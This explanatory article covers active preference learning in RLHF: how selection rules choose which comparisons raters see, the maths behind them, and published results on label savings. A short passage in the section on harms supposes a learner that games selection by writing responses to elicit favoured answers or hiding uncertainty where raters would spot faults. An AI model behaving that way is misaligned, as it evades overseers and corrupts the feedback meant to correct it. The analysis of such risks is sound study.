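# Risks and benefits of letting the learner choose which comparisons humans judge

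## What does it mean for a learner to choose the comparisons?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of which of two outputs is better. Developers use it mainly for language models, because people usually find it easier to say which of two answers they prefer than to write the ideal answer. In each comparison, a person called a rater sees a prompt and two responses, and picks the better response. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that Meta's language model Llama 2 started from 1.5 million comparisons taken from open datasets.

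In the simplest arrangement, someone collects all the comparisons before training begins. Standard RLHF methods work this way, as Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) point out in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. In active learning, by contrast, the current state of the learner (the system trained on the answers) helps determine which comparisons raters see next. The learner "chooses" only in the sense that engineers write a selection rule, a procedure that uses the learner's current estimates to pick the comparisons. The procedure doesn't require the learner to deliberate or want anything.

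### One comparison, followed round the loop

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, gives an example. The prompt is to classify the sentiment of a passage as negative or positive, without giving reasons. The passage is a remark that about 20% of our water comes from foods such as lettuce and celery. A language model with nine billion parameters writes sixteen responses, which make 120 possible pairs. Some of these pairs would waste a rater's time. The selection rule ranked "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which differ only in wording, as the least informative pair. It ranked "positive" and "Neutral." as the most informative, since they classify the passage differently.

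A rater now reads the pair and picks one. In these experiments, the rater is a model based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices, but a person could answer the same question in a deployed system. Suppose the rater picks "Neutral."

The answer goes first to the reward model, which scores responses and learns its scores from the raters' choices. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

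P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Suppose the reward model currently gives "Neutral." a score of 1.2 and "positive" a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the formula gives a 69% chance that a rater prefers "Neutral." Equal scores would give 50%, and a difference of 3 about 95%. Adding ten points to both scores would not change the probability, because the formula uses only the difference.

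Training then adjusts the reward model to make the observed choice more probable. The size of the push on the score difference equals the probability the model had given to the other outcome. Choosing "Neutral." therefore pushes with strength 0.31, while choosing "positive" would have pushed the opposite way with strength 0.69.

The language model is then updated. In the DeepMind system, its training signal for a response is the predicted chance that the response wins, minus one half. If the updated reward model gives "Neutral." a 71% chance of beating "positive", the signal is +0.21 for "Neutral." and −0.21 for "positive", and the language model becomes more likely to write "Neutral." and less likely to write "positive". Asghari and colleagues add a small positive constant to every signal, without which performance eventually collapsed, and a penalty that keeps the model near a running average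 of its recent versions. Each batch of 64 prompts updates both models, and the updated language model writes the responses for the next batch.

Some systems have no separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced one such method, known as DPO. It scores a response using a constant times the logarithm of a ratio. The ratio is the probability that the language model in training gives the response, divided by the probability that a fixed reference model gives it. The full score includes another term, but this cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. Putting the score into the Bradley–Terry formula lets developers train the language model directly on the raters' choices, so the same network serves as both language model and reward model.

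### Where the learner can influence the questions

The DeepMind system uses its estimates only to choose which responses to pair. It takes the prompts in a fixed random order, and its developers leave the selection of prompts to future work. *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that selects prompts together with their responses. The method ranks candidates by how spread out the language model's output probabilities are and by how certain the model's implied preferences are.

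A learner can also write new prompts. In *CoAct* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026), which trains models on mathematics and physics problems, the model receives problems it has verifiably solved and writes similar ones. The system keeps a new problem only if the model's repeated attempts at it mostly agree, and the model supplies the label itself. The new problems add training data where the model is already competent, and no rater looks at them.

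A second way the learner can influence the comparisons is by writing the responses. If it is the only source of responses and never produces a certain kind of answer, no selection rule can show that answer to a rater. Designers can reduce this influence by taking responses from other sources. Melikidze and colleagues use thirty openly available language models from twelve families, so their learner, a reward model, writes no responses and only affects which two are compared. Thirty responses still give 435 possible pairs for each prompt. In their experiments, a large language model does the judging.

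Raters also differ, and a learner can help choose who answers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give each rater a reliability number for each subject area and multiply the score difference in the Bradley–Terry formula by it. With the earlier difference of 0.8, a rater with reliability 2 would prefer the higher-scoring response 83% of the time, one with reliability 0.5 would prefer it 60% of the time, and one with reliability 0 would choose at random. Their algorithm selects the conversation and the rater together, so a question about economics can go to someone whose past answers on economics were consistent. The method assumes a single underlying scoring of responses and defines reliability as agreement with it, so a rater who holds different values would look much the same as a careless one.

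Finally, a learner can influence whether a human judges a pair. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, Ji, He and Gu (2024) send a pair to a rater only when the model's uncertainty about the answer exceeds a threshold. Otherwise, the model trains on its own predicted answer. Raters never saw about half the pairs in their experiment.

Xu and colleagues are warier of confident mistakes. Their model attempts each problem several times, and the most frequent final answer becomes the preferred response and the least frequent the rejected one. When few attempts agree, they may send the pair to a trusted source of labels, which they call an oracle. Because a model can give the same wrong answer every time, they also send the oracle some pairs on which the attempts agree, choosing those whose problems are furthest, in the model's internal representation, from problems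 it has verifiably solved. This is a modest precaution, though the model's own representation still determines which of those pairs are checked.

The learner may also come to influence how the question is worded. Asghari and colleagues suggest that as responses grow too complex for people to compare unaided, an AI system could frame the comparison, for instance by offering a rationale for one response that the rater then checks. They have not built this, but it would let the learner influence how raters understand a choice as well as which choices they see.

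### Influence without a selection rule

A learner that writes the responses still influences the comparisons when pairs are chosen at random. Asghari and colleagues also tested a version of their system that draws two of the sixteen responses at random. The draw doesn't use an estimate of uncertainty, but the latest language model writes every response, so each update changes what raters see next.

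Companies were doing this on a larger scale some years earlier. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained the best assistant they could, had crowdworkers compare its responses, retrained on the new and old comparisons together, and repeated the process. This made the comparisons harder, because better responses were harder to tell apart. The final reward model matched raters' choices on 74% of comparisons from the original models, 70% from an intermediate set (in which a reward model had picked out better responses) and 67% from the newest models. This kind of training also narrows the range of what a model writes, so the responses risked becoming more alike. The developers put several versions of the model into use at once to keep some variety, which they described as a partial fix.

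There are good reasons to accept this influence. Bai and colleagues compared two training runs with equal amounts of data, one using only the original comparisons and the other using an even mixture of old and new. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the assistant trained on the mixture. A fixed set of comparisons can also fail badly. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games from comparisons of short video clips. When all the comparisons came from the beginning of training, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and kept up the same rally endlessly. The reward model had captured only part of the game, and no later comparison corrected it.

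The useful baseline for judging a selection rule is a random one, which draws comparisons uniformly from the same candidate pool of prompts and responses and uses the same number of labels. This baseline isolates the effect of the rule, but it doesn't measure any effect the learner has already had on the pool.

### Older practices with the same idea

The most familiar similar method is computerised adaptive testing, which is used in the NCLEX, the licensing exam for nurses in the United States. *NCLEX Item Selection* (NCSBN, 2013) explains that the computer re-estimates a candidate's ability after every answer, then picks a question that the candidate should have a 50% chance of getting right. A correct answer leads to a harder question, and the estimate becomes more certain as the candidate answers more questions. The mathematics is close to Bradley–Terry, with the candidate's ability compared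 against the question's difficulty. But an exam of this kind draws on a large bank of questions, none written by the candidate, that its makers have already calibrated on many people. A learner that generates its own responses has no such bank. *Adaptive comparative judgement* describes a method closer to RLHF that schools have adopted, in which an algorithm picks pairs of students' work, assessors say which is better, and their choices build up into a ranking.

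Optimal experimental design is the general statistical theory of where to measure. An experimenter estimating the slope of a straight line from ten measurements does best to take five at each end of the range, and can work that out before taking any. With yes-or-no answers of the Bradley–Terry kind, the best design can't be worked out in advance, because how much a comparison reveals depends on the scores the experimenter is trying to find. The experimenter has to choose comparisons using provisional estimates and revise the design as those estimates improve. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, accordingly treat collecting human feedback as an adaptive design problem, covering both the comparisons and the people who answer them.

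Market researchers have used adaptive questions to find out what people want from products. In conjoint analysis, a respondent compares descriptions of products, such as two laptops that differ in price, weight and battery life, and the researcher infers how much each feature is worth to that person. Adaptive versions build the next question from the respondent's earlier answers. One long-established rule pairs products that the current estimates rate about equally. *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, by Toubia, Hauser and Simester, proposes another rule, which adapts each respondent's set of options from question to question. Of the three practices, adaptive conjoint analysis is closest to RLHF in what it measures, because both estimate preferences from choices.

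Christiano and colleagues were early to apply the idea to deep learning. They fitted an ensemble of three reward models to the same answers, drew ten times as many candidate pairs of clips as they needed, and sent people the pairs on which the models disagreed most. They called the method a crude approximation and reported that it made performance worse on some tasks. Despite this, selection by disagreement is still used, and the DeepMind system of 2026 applies the same principle with an ensemble of a hundred models.

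### Four kinds of harm

This arrangement raises several concerns, and a remedy for one may not address another. One concern is statistical distortion, an error in the estimates themselves. If early answers happen to make two responses look equally good, a rule that favours close calls will ask about them again, so past errors affect which data are collected next. This can happen even if every rater answers honestly. In a market research paper, *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, Hauser and Toubia (2005) found that choosing questions in this way caused bias.

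Coverage can be poor without any such error. The reward model may predict raters' choices very well on the comparisons it received, even though those comparisons include too few of the prompts or people the system will later serve.

The selection may also change how raters work. Someone who spends an afternoon on near-ties, pairs whose two responses have almost the same estimated score, may become slower or more careless than someone who sees a random mixture. The questions can also show raters how far the learning has progressed, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) observes.

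All of this can happen with a learner that has no aims beyond fitting the data. Exploitation requires a learner that does better, by its own measure, when raters see some questions and not others, and that can act on the difference. Such a learner might write responses that elicit the answers it favours, or keep its uncertainty estimates low on the prompts where a rater would notice a fault.

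## How does a learner decide which comparison to ask about?

The extent of these harms depends partly on which comparisons the selection rule ranks as informative. Most rules start from Fisher information, a measure of how much one answer should narrow the estimate of a model's parameters. Many current rules are variations on the formula for Fisher information under the Bradley–Terry model.

### The information in one answer

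If the model gives response A a probability p, training pushes the score difference by 1 − p when the rater picks A and by −p when the rater picks B, as in the sentiment example. If p is correct, these pushes average out to zero over many answers. Fisher information is the average of their squares:

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

A comparison gives the most information, 0.25, when the judge is equally likely to choose either option (p = 0.5). The information falls to 0.09 at p = 0.9 and to about 0.01 at p = 0.99.

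Information from separate answers adds up. The lecture slides of Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* give the standard result that the variance of an unbiased estimate can't fall below one divided by the total information. A hundred answers at p = 0.5 give a total information of 25, so the standard error of the score difference can be as low as 0.2. At p = 0.9, reaching the same total would take about 278 answers.

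Under the Rasch model of educational testing, the counterpart of Bradley–Terry, each question also carries p(1 − p) of information, so an adaptive exam picks questions that the candidate has an even chance of getting right. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) makes the same point about comparisons using chess, where a game between a world champion and a beginner reveals little about either player.

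An exam of this kind estimates one number, but a reward model has many parameters. Suppose it describes each response by a list of features, such as accuracy and brevity, and computes the score as a weighted sum of them. Let d be the list of differences between the two responses' features. The information in an answer is then a matrix:

p(1 − p) · d dᵀ.

The outer product d dᵀ is a table whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th difference times the j-th. If two responses are equally brief, every entry in the row and column for brevity is zero, and the rater's choice carries no information about how much brevity matters.

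One of the two factors can be large when the other is zero. If a response is paired with an exact copy of itself, the model predicts 0.5, so p(1 − p) is at its maximum, but d is zero, so the comparison provides no information. A rule based only on how close the prediction is to 0.5 would still rank this comparison at the top.

### Taking earlier answers into account

A learner gains less from another question about accuracy if it has already asked many. D-optimal design, a statistical method for choosing experiments, accounts for this by adding the information matrices of all the answers so far into a total, M. The weights that remain plausible form an ellipsoid whose volume shrinks as the determinant of M grows, so the method picks the comparison that increases this determinant most.

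Adding one comparison multiplies the determinant by 1 + p(1 − p)·dᵀM⁻¹d, so the rule amounts to choosing the pair with the largest value of

p(1 − p) · dᵀM⁻¹d.

The term dᵀM⁻¹d is approximately the variance of the current estimate of the score difference. It is large when the two responses differ in ways that earlier comparisons did not cover.

Suppose earlier answers supplied 10 units of information about accuracy and 1 about brevity, so that M = diag(10, 1). One candidate pair differs by one unit in accuracy only, and the model predicts an even split, so the pair scores 0.25 × 1/10 = 0.025. Another pair differs by one unit in brevity only, and the model predicts the winner with probability 0.9, so the pair scores 0.09 × 1 = 0.09. The learner therefore asks about the brevity pair, although its answer carries only about a third as much information when M is ignored (0.09 against 0.25). If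 the prediction stayed at 0.9, the learner would ask 29 such questions about brevity before the accuracy pair scored higher.

At the start, M may have no inverse because the first few answers don't cover every feature. The usual remedy is to add a small constant to each diagonal entry, which amounts to assuming that extreme weights are unlikely. Other ways to summarise M include A-optimal design, which minimises the average variance of the weights, and G-optimal design, which minimises the variance of the least certain prediction. Shen and colleagues prefer D-optimality partly because they don't have to specify in advance which predictions matter.

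### Noise and reducible uncertainty

A prediction of 0.5 can mean that raters would split evenly, or that the learner has too few answers to predict which response they would choose. More answers would remove only the second kind of uncertainty, so it is called reducible. An ensemble, a set of models fitted to the same answers, can help tell the two apart.

Suppose ten reward models each predict the probability that a human will prefer the first item in a pair. For a pair of limericks, all ten predict 0.5. For a pair of explanations of a tax rule, five predict 0.1 and five predict 0.9. The mean prediction is 0.5 in both cases, but the human's choice between the explanations would be evidence against half of the models, while a choice between the limericks would not favor any model over the others.

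The variance of the predictions shows the difference. It is 0 for the limericks. For the tax explanations, every prediction lies 0.4 from the mean, so the variance is 0.4² = 0.16.

Expected information gain also measures this, in bits. The entropy of a prediction with probability p is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and about 0.47 bits when p is 0.1 or 0.9. The gain is the entropy of the mean prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. For the limericks this is 1 − 1 = 0 bits, and for the tax explanations it is 1 − 0.47, or about 0.53 bits.

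Bayes' rule gives the same figure. Before the rater answers, the two halves of the ensemble are equally credible, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty about which half is right. Suppose the rater picks the response that five of the models gave a 90% chance of being chosen. That choice was nine times as likely under those models as under the others, so their credibility rises from 50% to 90%. This leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, a reduction of 0.53 bits.

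A rule that uses only the entropy of the mean prediction gives both comparisons a score of 1 bit. Information gain is higher for comparisons where the model is uncertain but the human can answer clearly, as Stanford's slides summarise it.

D-optimal design makes a similar distinction without an ensemble. If the learner has already asked many similar questions about limericks, dᵀM⁻¹d is small for another such pair, even if the predicted outcome is close to 50–50. Shen and colleagues point out that the two approaches coincide when the plausible weights follow a Gaussian distribution, because the entropy of that distribution depends on the logarithm of the determinant. Both approaches rely on a sound measure of uncertainty, but the members of an ensemble will disagree little about a mistake they share.

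### Selection rules for large networks

For a language model with billions of parameters, M would have billions of rows and columns, so practical rules replace d, M or both with something smaller.

Shen and colleagues apply D-optimal design only to the final layer of the reward model. A language model turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers. A small network with three hidden layers transforms the list, and the final layer takes a weighted sum of the transformed numbers to produce the score. The design uses these transformed numbers as its features.

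Each round of the main experiment starts with 500 prompts and ten responses to each, which make 22,500 possible pairs. The procedure keeps 20,000 of these as the candidate pool and uses the current network to compute d and p for each. It then selects a batch, gets the labels from a strong reward model standing in for a rater, and retrains the whole network, so the features change from round to round.

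Finding the best batch exactly would mean comparing a vast number of subsets. Shen and colleagues instead start with the whole pool and calculate how quickly the determinant falls as each pair's weight shrinks. This rate is proportional to p(1 − p)·dᵀM⁻¹d, where M now covers the whole pool, and the pairs with the highest rates form the batch. The shortcut is fast, but it gives two nearly identical pairs nearly identical scores, so both may end up in the batch. A second version adds the information from earlier rounds to M.

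Both versions generally did better than the six alternatives in tests on two datasets and three language models. A two-dimensional illustration suggests why. Choosing the pairs with the most even predictions mostly linked points with similar scores, while choosing the pairs with the largest predicted gaps repeatedly used extreme points. D-optimal selection spread its comparisons out and often compared several points with a common anchor. But the method depends on the quality of the features, because M can't show whether they leave out something raters care about.

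**Ensemble disagreement.** Melikidze and colleagues estimate uncertainty with several small networks on top of one fixed language model. Each network scores a response separately. The mean of these scores is the estimated score, and their standard deviation is the uncertainty.

Their training includes two penalties that safeguard this measure. The first keeps each network's scores centred near zero. Only score differences affect the predictions, so without this penalty one network's scores could drift ten points above another's while both made identical predictions, and the standard deviation would show a disagreement that didn't exist. The second ties each network to its own random starting point, so that the networks don't all settle on the same solution.

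InfoMax, one of the rules tested, uses these estimates to select the pair with the widest range of plausible predictions. Imagine four responses with mean scores of 2, 0.2, 0 and −2. The networks' scores vary little for the best and worst responses, with standard deviations of 0.2, but vary more for the middle two, with standard deviations of 1. InfoMax adds and subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation (one in this example) to get a high and a low score for each response. The chance that the 0.2 response beats the 0 response then ranges from 14% to 90%, the widest range of any pair, so InfoMax selects that pair. The chance that the best response beats the worst ranges only from 97% to 99%.

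These ranges can exaggerate the uncertainty. If the networks that give one response a high score also give the other a high score, the difference between the two scores may vary much less across networks than either score does. Computing the variance of the predicted probabilities, as in the tax example, avoids this problem.

Ji and colleagues use an uncertainty threshold to decide separately for each pair whether to ask a person, so they don't need to rank the pairs. Their theoretical version assumes that the score is a weighted sum of known features. It measures uncertainty as the square root of dᵀM⁻¹d, the same quantity that appears in D-optimal design. For real language models, they instead use the gap between the two predicted scores.

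Raters see only the pairs with a gap below 1.5. Above that, the model gives one response at least an 82% chance and supplies the label itself. (The published formula has the inequality reversed, but the surrounding text and the query counts fit this description.)

The replacement does not distinguish noise from reducible uncertainty. A small gap may mean that raters would disagree, and a large one may be a confident mistake, which training on the model's own label then reinforces. In one test, Ji and colleagues lowered the threshold from 1.5 to 1.0, which halved the number of human labels and increased the number the model supplied. The model's score on a truthfulness benchmark rose from 45.5 to 48.4, but its score on school mathematics problems fell from 28.5 to 20.4, below the 27.9 it had scored before any preference training. At the higher threshold, the model's own labels were still useful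 on balance. The version that trained on the confident pairs averaged 59.0 across six benchmarks, compared with about 58.5 for versions that discarded them.

**The language model's gradients.** *ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) builds its rule on DPO, in which the language model also serves as the reward model. The rule uses the gradient of a response's score in place of the response's features, and the difference between two responses' gradients in place of d. The gradient lists how much a slight change in each of the model's parameters would change the score.

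In each round, the current language model writes three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gives 3,000 pairs. The rule ranks the pairs by dᵀM⁻¹d, where M adds up the gradient differences of the pairs already selected. It updates M after each choice, which moves similar pairs down the ranking and reduces duplication within the batch. After fifty choices, a reward model labels the selected pairs in these experiments, and the language model trains on them and writes new responses.

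A full gradient is as large as the model, so Lin and colleagues compute gradients only for a small set of add-on parameters, equal to 1–2% of the model's weights, and then compress each gradient at random to 8,192 numbers. They also scale all gradients to the same size, because a response's length affects the size of its gradient and the rule would otherwise select partly by response length.

Lin and colleagues' criterion leaves out p(1 − p), so it gives higher scores to pairs unlike those already selected, regardless of how easy the answer is to predict. With M = diag(10, 1), the accuracy pair would score 0.1 and the brevity pair 1, whatever the predicted probabilities. A bound on the error in the estimated score difference supports the rule theoretically. The proof covers very wide, fully connected networks, and they argue that the conclusion extends to the transformers used as language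 models.

They also tested whether the best data depend on the model being trained. They fine-tuned two copies of a small model on different material, then trained each copy on three sets of comparisons. One set gave the best result for one copy and the worst for the other. This supports choosing comparisons to suit the particular learner, though doing so also gives that learner's current state more influence over what raters see.

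### The case for near-ties

In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) want the learner to predict the preferred response correctly for every pair in the pool, which requires only the sign of each score difference. They argue that D-optimal and G-optimal designs have the wrong target because they are meant to estimate the scores precisely.

Their simpler algorithm puts a confidence interval around each estimated difference and picks the pair whose interval would have to shrink the most to exclude zero. It calculates this amount as the interval's half-width minus the size of the estimated difference.

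Consider three pairs:

| Pair | Estimated gap | Half-width | Half-width minus gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 2.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Recipes | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Jokes | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

Zhao and Jun's rule chooses the recipes. A rule based only on the width of the interval would choose the poems, but their interval runs from 0.5 to 3.5, so it is already clear which poem raters prefer. A rule based on the smallest gap would choose the jokes, even though earlier answers have narrowed their interval considerably.

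Zhao and Jun's theoretical example shows how much the target can matter. It has d separate features, all with a gap of 1 except the last, which has a much smaller gap, ε. A rule that reduces the widest interval spreads its questions almost evenly and needs on the order of d/ε² labels to determine every sign. Zhao and Jun's rule needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 features and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels versus 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. They designed the example to make the two rules differ, so it doesn't predict how many fewer labels their rule would need on ordinary data.

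Choosing the smallest gaps can fail. In one simulation, 40 of the 100 pairs were close calls that all varied along nearly the same direction. The smallest-gap rule used most of its labels on them and gathered little information about the other directions. It reliably determined far fewer signs than any other rule tested, including random selection. On real preference data, D-optimal selection started well and then slowed, while the smallest-gap rule started slowly and caught up later. The combined rule did well throughout.

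Zhao and Jun assume that no pair is exactly tied. If two responses are equally good, no number of answers will reveal a winner, and a rule designed to find one may keep selecting that pair. They also assume that raters' choices follow a fixed statistical model however close the pair is, which may not hold when raters are tired or hurried.

### The case for large gaps

Melikidze and colleagues propose rules with nearly the opposite aim. DeltaUCB computes the highest plausible probability that one response beats another, and selects the pair with the largest value. Among the four responses scored 2, 0.2, 0 and −2, it picks the best and the worst, for which this probability is 99%. A related rule, DRTS, draws a random plausible score for each response and picks the response with the highest score. It then draws new scores and picks the response with the lowest, so the selected pair varies.

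Asking about a comparison whose result the learner can predict with 99% confidence looks wasteful by Fisher information, since the answer teaches it very little. But Melikidze and colleagues judge the data mainly by how well it trains a language model. They argue that pairing a clearly better response with a clearly worse one gives a less noisy training signal than pairing two good responses that differ only slightly.

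The mathematics of DPO supports this argument. Training normally starts with the language model identical to the reference model, so the ratio that defines each response's score is one, and its logarithm is zero. Because all responses start with equal scores, the language model gives each response in a pair a 50% chance of winning, even when a separate ensemble gives one of them a 99% chance.

Each answer therefore begins with a push of 0.5 towards the chosen response. If raters pick the better response with probability q, the average push towards it is 0.5q − 0.5(1 − q), or q − 0.5. This is 0.49 for a pair where q is 99% and 0.05 for a pair where q is 55%, so the first pair moves the language model towards the better response about ten times as strongly. But an answer about the second pair is more useful for estimating the score difference, because it carries 25 times as much Fisher information.

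The same calculation helps explain an apparent conflict between the results of Melikidze and colleagues and those of Lin and colleagues. Lin and colleagues tested the method of Muldrew and colleagues, which selects partly for large gaps. On one model, it started well but ended up worse than random selection. The gaps in that test came from the language model being trained. Early on, some of its confident predictions were wrong, and an answer could correct them. Later, most were right, and training on a pair that the model already separates by a wide margin hardly changes it. With a gap of 3, a correct answer gives a push of only 0.05. In the experiments of Melikidze and colleagues, a separate ensemble estimated the gaps, and the language model had not yet learned from the selected pairs.

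### Different goals, and incomplete evidence

It can be reasonable to ask about either near-ties or large gaps. Stanford's textbook chapter *Action* distinguishes between learning preferences as accurately as possible (the measurement perspective) and making good decisions despite uncertainty (the reward-maximisation perspective). Zhao and Jun take the measurement perspective and want a reward model that can identify the best response and also distinguish the second-best from the third. This accuracy becomes more useful as a language model improves and its responses become more similar. A developer who will use the comparisons directly to train a language model has more reason to want large gaps.

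Melikidze and colleagues tested both uses by training a new reward model and a new language model on each set of selected comparisons, with a large language model as judge. The table shows the improvement over the starting model. DeltaQwen, in the final row, is a fixed rule that pairs a response from a 32-billion-parameter model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model and treats the larger model's response as better.

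| Selection rule | Reward model benchmark | Mean of four language model benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.278 | +0.046 |
| InfoMax | +0.297 | +0.016 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.339 | +0.120 |
| DRTS | +0.312 | +0.127 |
| DeltaQwen | +0.100 | +0.137 |

DeltaQwen's data produced the best language model in the table but by far the worst reward model, so a method can do well at one of the two goals and very badly at the other. InfoMax shows a weaker form of the reverse pattern. It did worse than random selection for the language model and slightly better for the reward model, though that small advantage is just within the 0.02 that Melikidze and colleagues treat as chance variation.

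DeltaUCB doesn't fit a neat division between methods, because it also came first on the reward model benchmark. This may be because its candidates came from thirty language models, so pairs with large gaps could still vary widely in content. DeltaQwen, which draws on only two models, lacks that variety. The training method also matters. Random selection did much better when Melikidze and colleagues replaced DPO with two other preference-training methods, though only with a large dataset.

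These results don't settle whether to ask about near-ties or large gaps. InfoMax selects comparisons with wide uncertainty, which aren't necessarily near-ties, and neither research group tested the other's rule. Zhao and Jun trained only the final layer of a reward model on top of a fixed language model. When they used it to pick the best of eight responses, it generally chose better than reward models trained with the competing rules, although some of the differences were within the margin of error. Their results don't show how much a more accurate reward model would improve a language model trained on its scores.

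## How many human judgements does this save?

Published estimates of the saving in human judgements range from more than 90% to none. The highest comes from the DeepMind system in the sentiment example, and the lowest from Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. The two teams used different selection rules and compared them with different alternatives, so their results conflict less than they appear to.

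### Ten times fewer labels than a fixed dataset

Asghari and colleagues started every run from the same nine-billion-parameter Gemma model, which had learned from example answers but not yet from comparisons. They took 202,000 prompts, on subjects such as writing, coding and science, from an internal collection. They trained on 200,000 of these, with one comparison per prompt, and kept 1,000 for tuning the methods and 1,000 for the final evaluation.

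In the evaluation, the trained model and the starting model each answered the 1,000 prompts, and the simulated rater gave the probability that it would prefer the trained model's answer. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so 50% would mean no improvement. The same rater had labelled the training comparisons.

The experiment compared four methods:

| Method | When the models update | Which two responses the rater sees |
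|---|---|---|
| Offline | Once, after all the labels have arrived | Two from the starting model |
| Periodic | After every 25,600 labels | Two from the latest retrained model |
| Online | After every 64 labels | A random two of sixteen from the current model |
| Information-directed | After every 64 labels | The two of the sixteen whose predicted outcome varies most across the ensemble |

The ensemble consists of 100 small networks on top of one shared language model. The information-directed method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate that the offline method reached with 200,000.

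Asghari and colleagues illustrate the difference with a school problem. A person walked at 10 km/h but would have gone 20 km further at 14 km/h, and the question is how far they walked. The offline model set up the right equations, made a mistake in the algebra and concluded that none of the multiple-choice answers was correct. The information-directed model divided 20 km by the 4 km/h difference to get five hours, which at 10 km/h gives 50 km. The researchers chose this example because it is simple and extreme, so it doesn't show how large the typical improvement is.

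### How much comes from choosing the pairs?

The tenfold figure compares the information-directed method with the offline one, and these differ in much more than the choice of pairs. Raters in the offline method see only responses from the starting model, while raters in the online methods see responses from the current model, so their answers give information about the mistakes it still makes.

The online methods also get more training out of each label. After every batch, they train the language model on the labelled pairs and on the highest- and lowest-scoring of the sixteen responses. They then train it on high- and low-scoring responses to another 64 prompts. The reward model supplies these scores, so the extra training needs more computing time but no more human judgements.

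Isolating the effect of the selection rule requires comparing the information-directed method with the online method, which draws its pairs at random. This comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the two language models learn from different labels and begin to write different responses, so their candidate pools diverge. But the online method is still much closer to a random baseline than the offline method is.

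The selection rule did help in this comparison. Asghari and colleagues conclude that online learning and uncertainty-guided selection each bring enormous gains. The newsletter *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP* reads the results the same way, saying that plain online and periodic training help but don't close the gap. However, Asghari and colleagues plot the difference as curves and don't convert it into a number of labels. The tenfold saving therefore comes from the whole system, and it's unclear how much of it is due to choosing pairs.

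In an earlier DeepMind experiment, *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) removed one of these complications by keeping the language model fixed and updating only the reward model. They needed far fewer queries to reach high performance when they used uncertainty to choose the comparisons. Their best rule was double Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible score for every response and picks the response with the highest score, then draws again to find a different response to pair with it.

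### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also project that their system would need one million labels to match offline training on one billion, a thousandfold saving. This is an extrapolation. They fitted the formula

w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b)

to the win rates of both methods, where n is the number of labels, and a and b are constants estimated separately for each method. A larger b means that the win rate approaches 100% faster.

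Setting the two formulas equal gives the number of offline labels that would match n information-directed labels. The saving grows in proportion to n^(k − 1), where k is the information-directed method's b divided by the offline method's b. For the saving to grow from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at one million, k has to be about 2.2. The saving at one million labels would be about 230 if k were 1.8 and about 2,400 if k were 2.4.

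A modest error in the fitted curves would therefore change the projection severalfold. The offline curve also has to stay accurate at up to 5,000 times as many labels as the experiment had training prompts, and the formula assumes that both win rates would eventually approach 100%. If offline training levelled off at a lower win rate, no number of labels would let it catch up, and the ratio would be meaningless.

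### No consistent gain over random pairs

Oh and colleagues gave their selection rule a harder test. Both arms of their experiment used continually updated DPO. The language model wrote several responses to each prompt, a judge labelled some of the pairs, and the model trained on the labelled pairs before writing more. The two arms had the same number of labels and differed only in how the pairs were picked.

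The selection rule applied the two criteria of Muldrew and colleagues in two stages. It first picked the prompts with the most spread-out output probabilities, then the pairs with the largest gap in implied scores.

The experiment covered harmlessness, helpfulness and general instruction following, with 10,000 examples for each. The four language models had 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. The judges were three reward models (one weak, one strong and one specialised in safety) and three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5. Oh and colleagues generally ran each combination three times.

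Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and model that Oh and colleagues report, including all six that used a GPT-5 judge. Many of the differences were no larger than the variation between runs, but some were substantial in one direction or the other. The table gives five examples, along with the change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, which they used to check whether training had damaged the model's general abilities.

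| Task and judge | Model | Win rate: random | Win rate: selected | Accuracy change: random | Accuracy change: selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Harmlessness, safety model | Gemma-2B | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Helpfulness, strong model | Llama-3.2-3B | 92.5% | 72.0% | −1.6 | −0.4 |
| Instructions, GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
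| Instructions, weak model | Llama-3.2-3B | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.1 | −9.4 |

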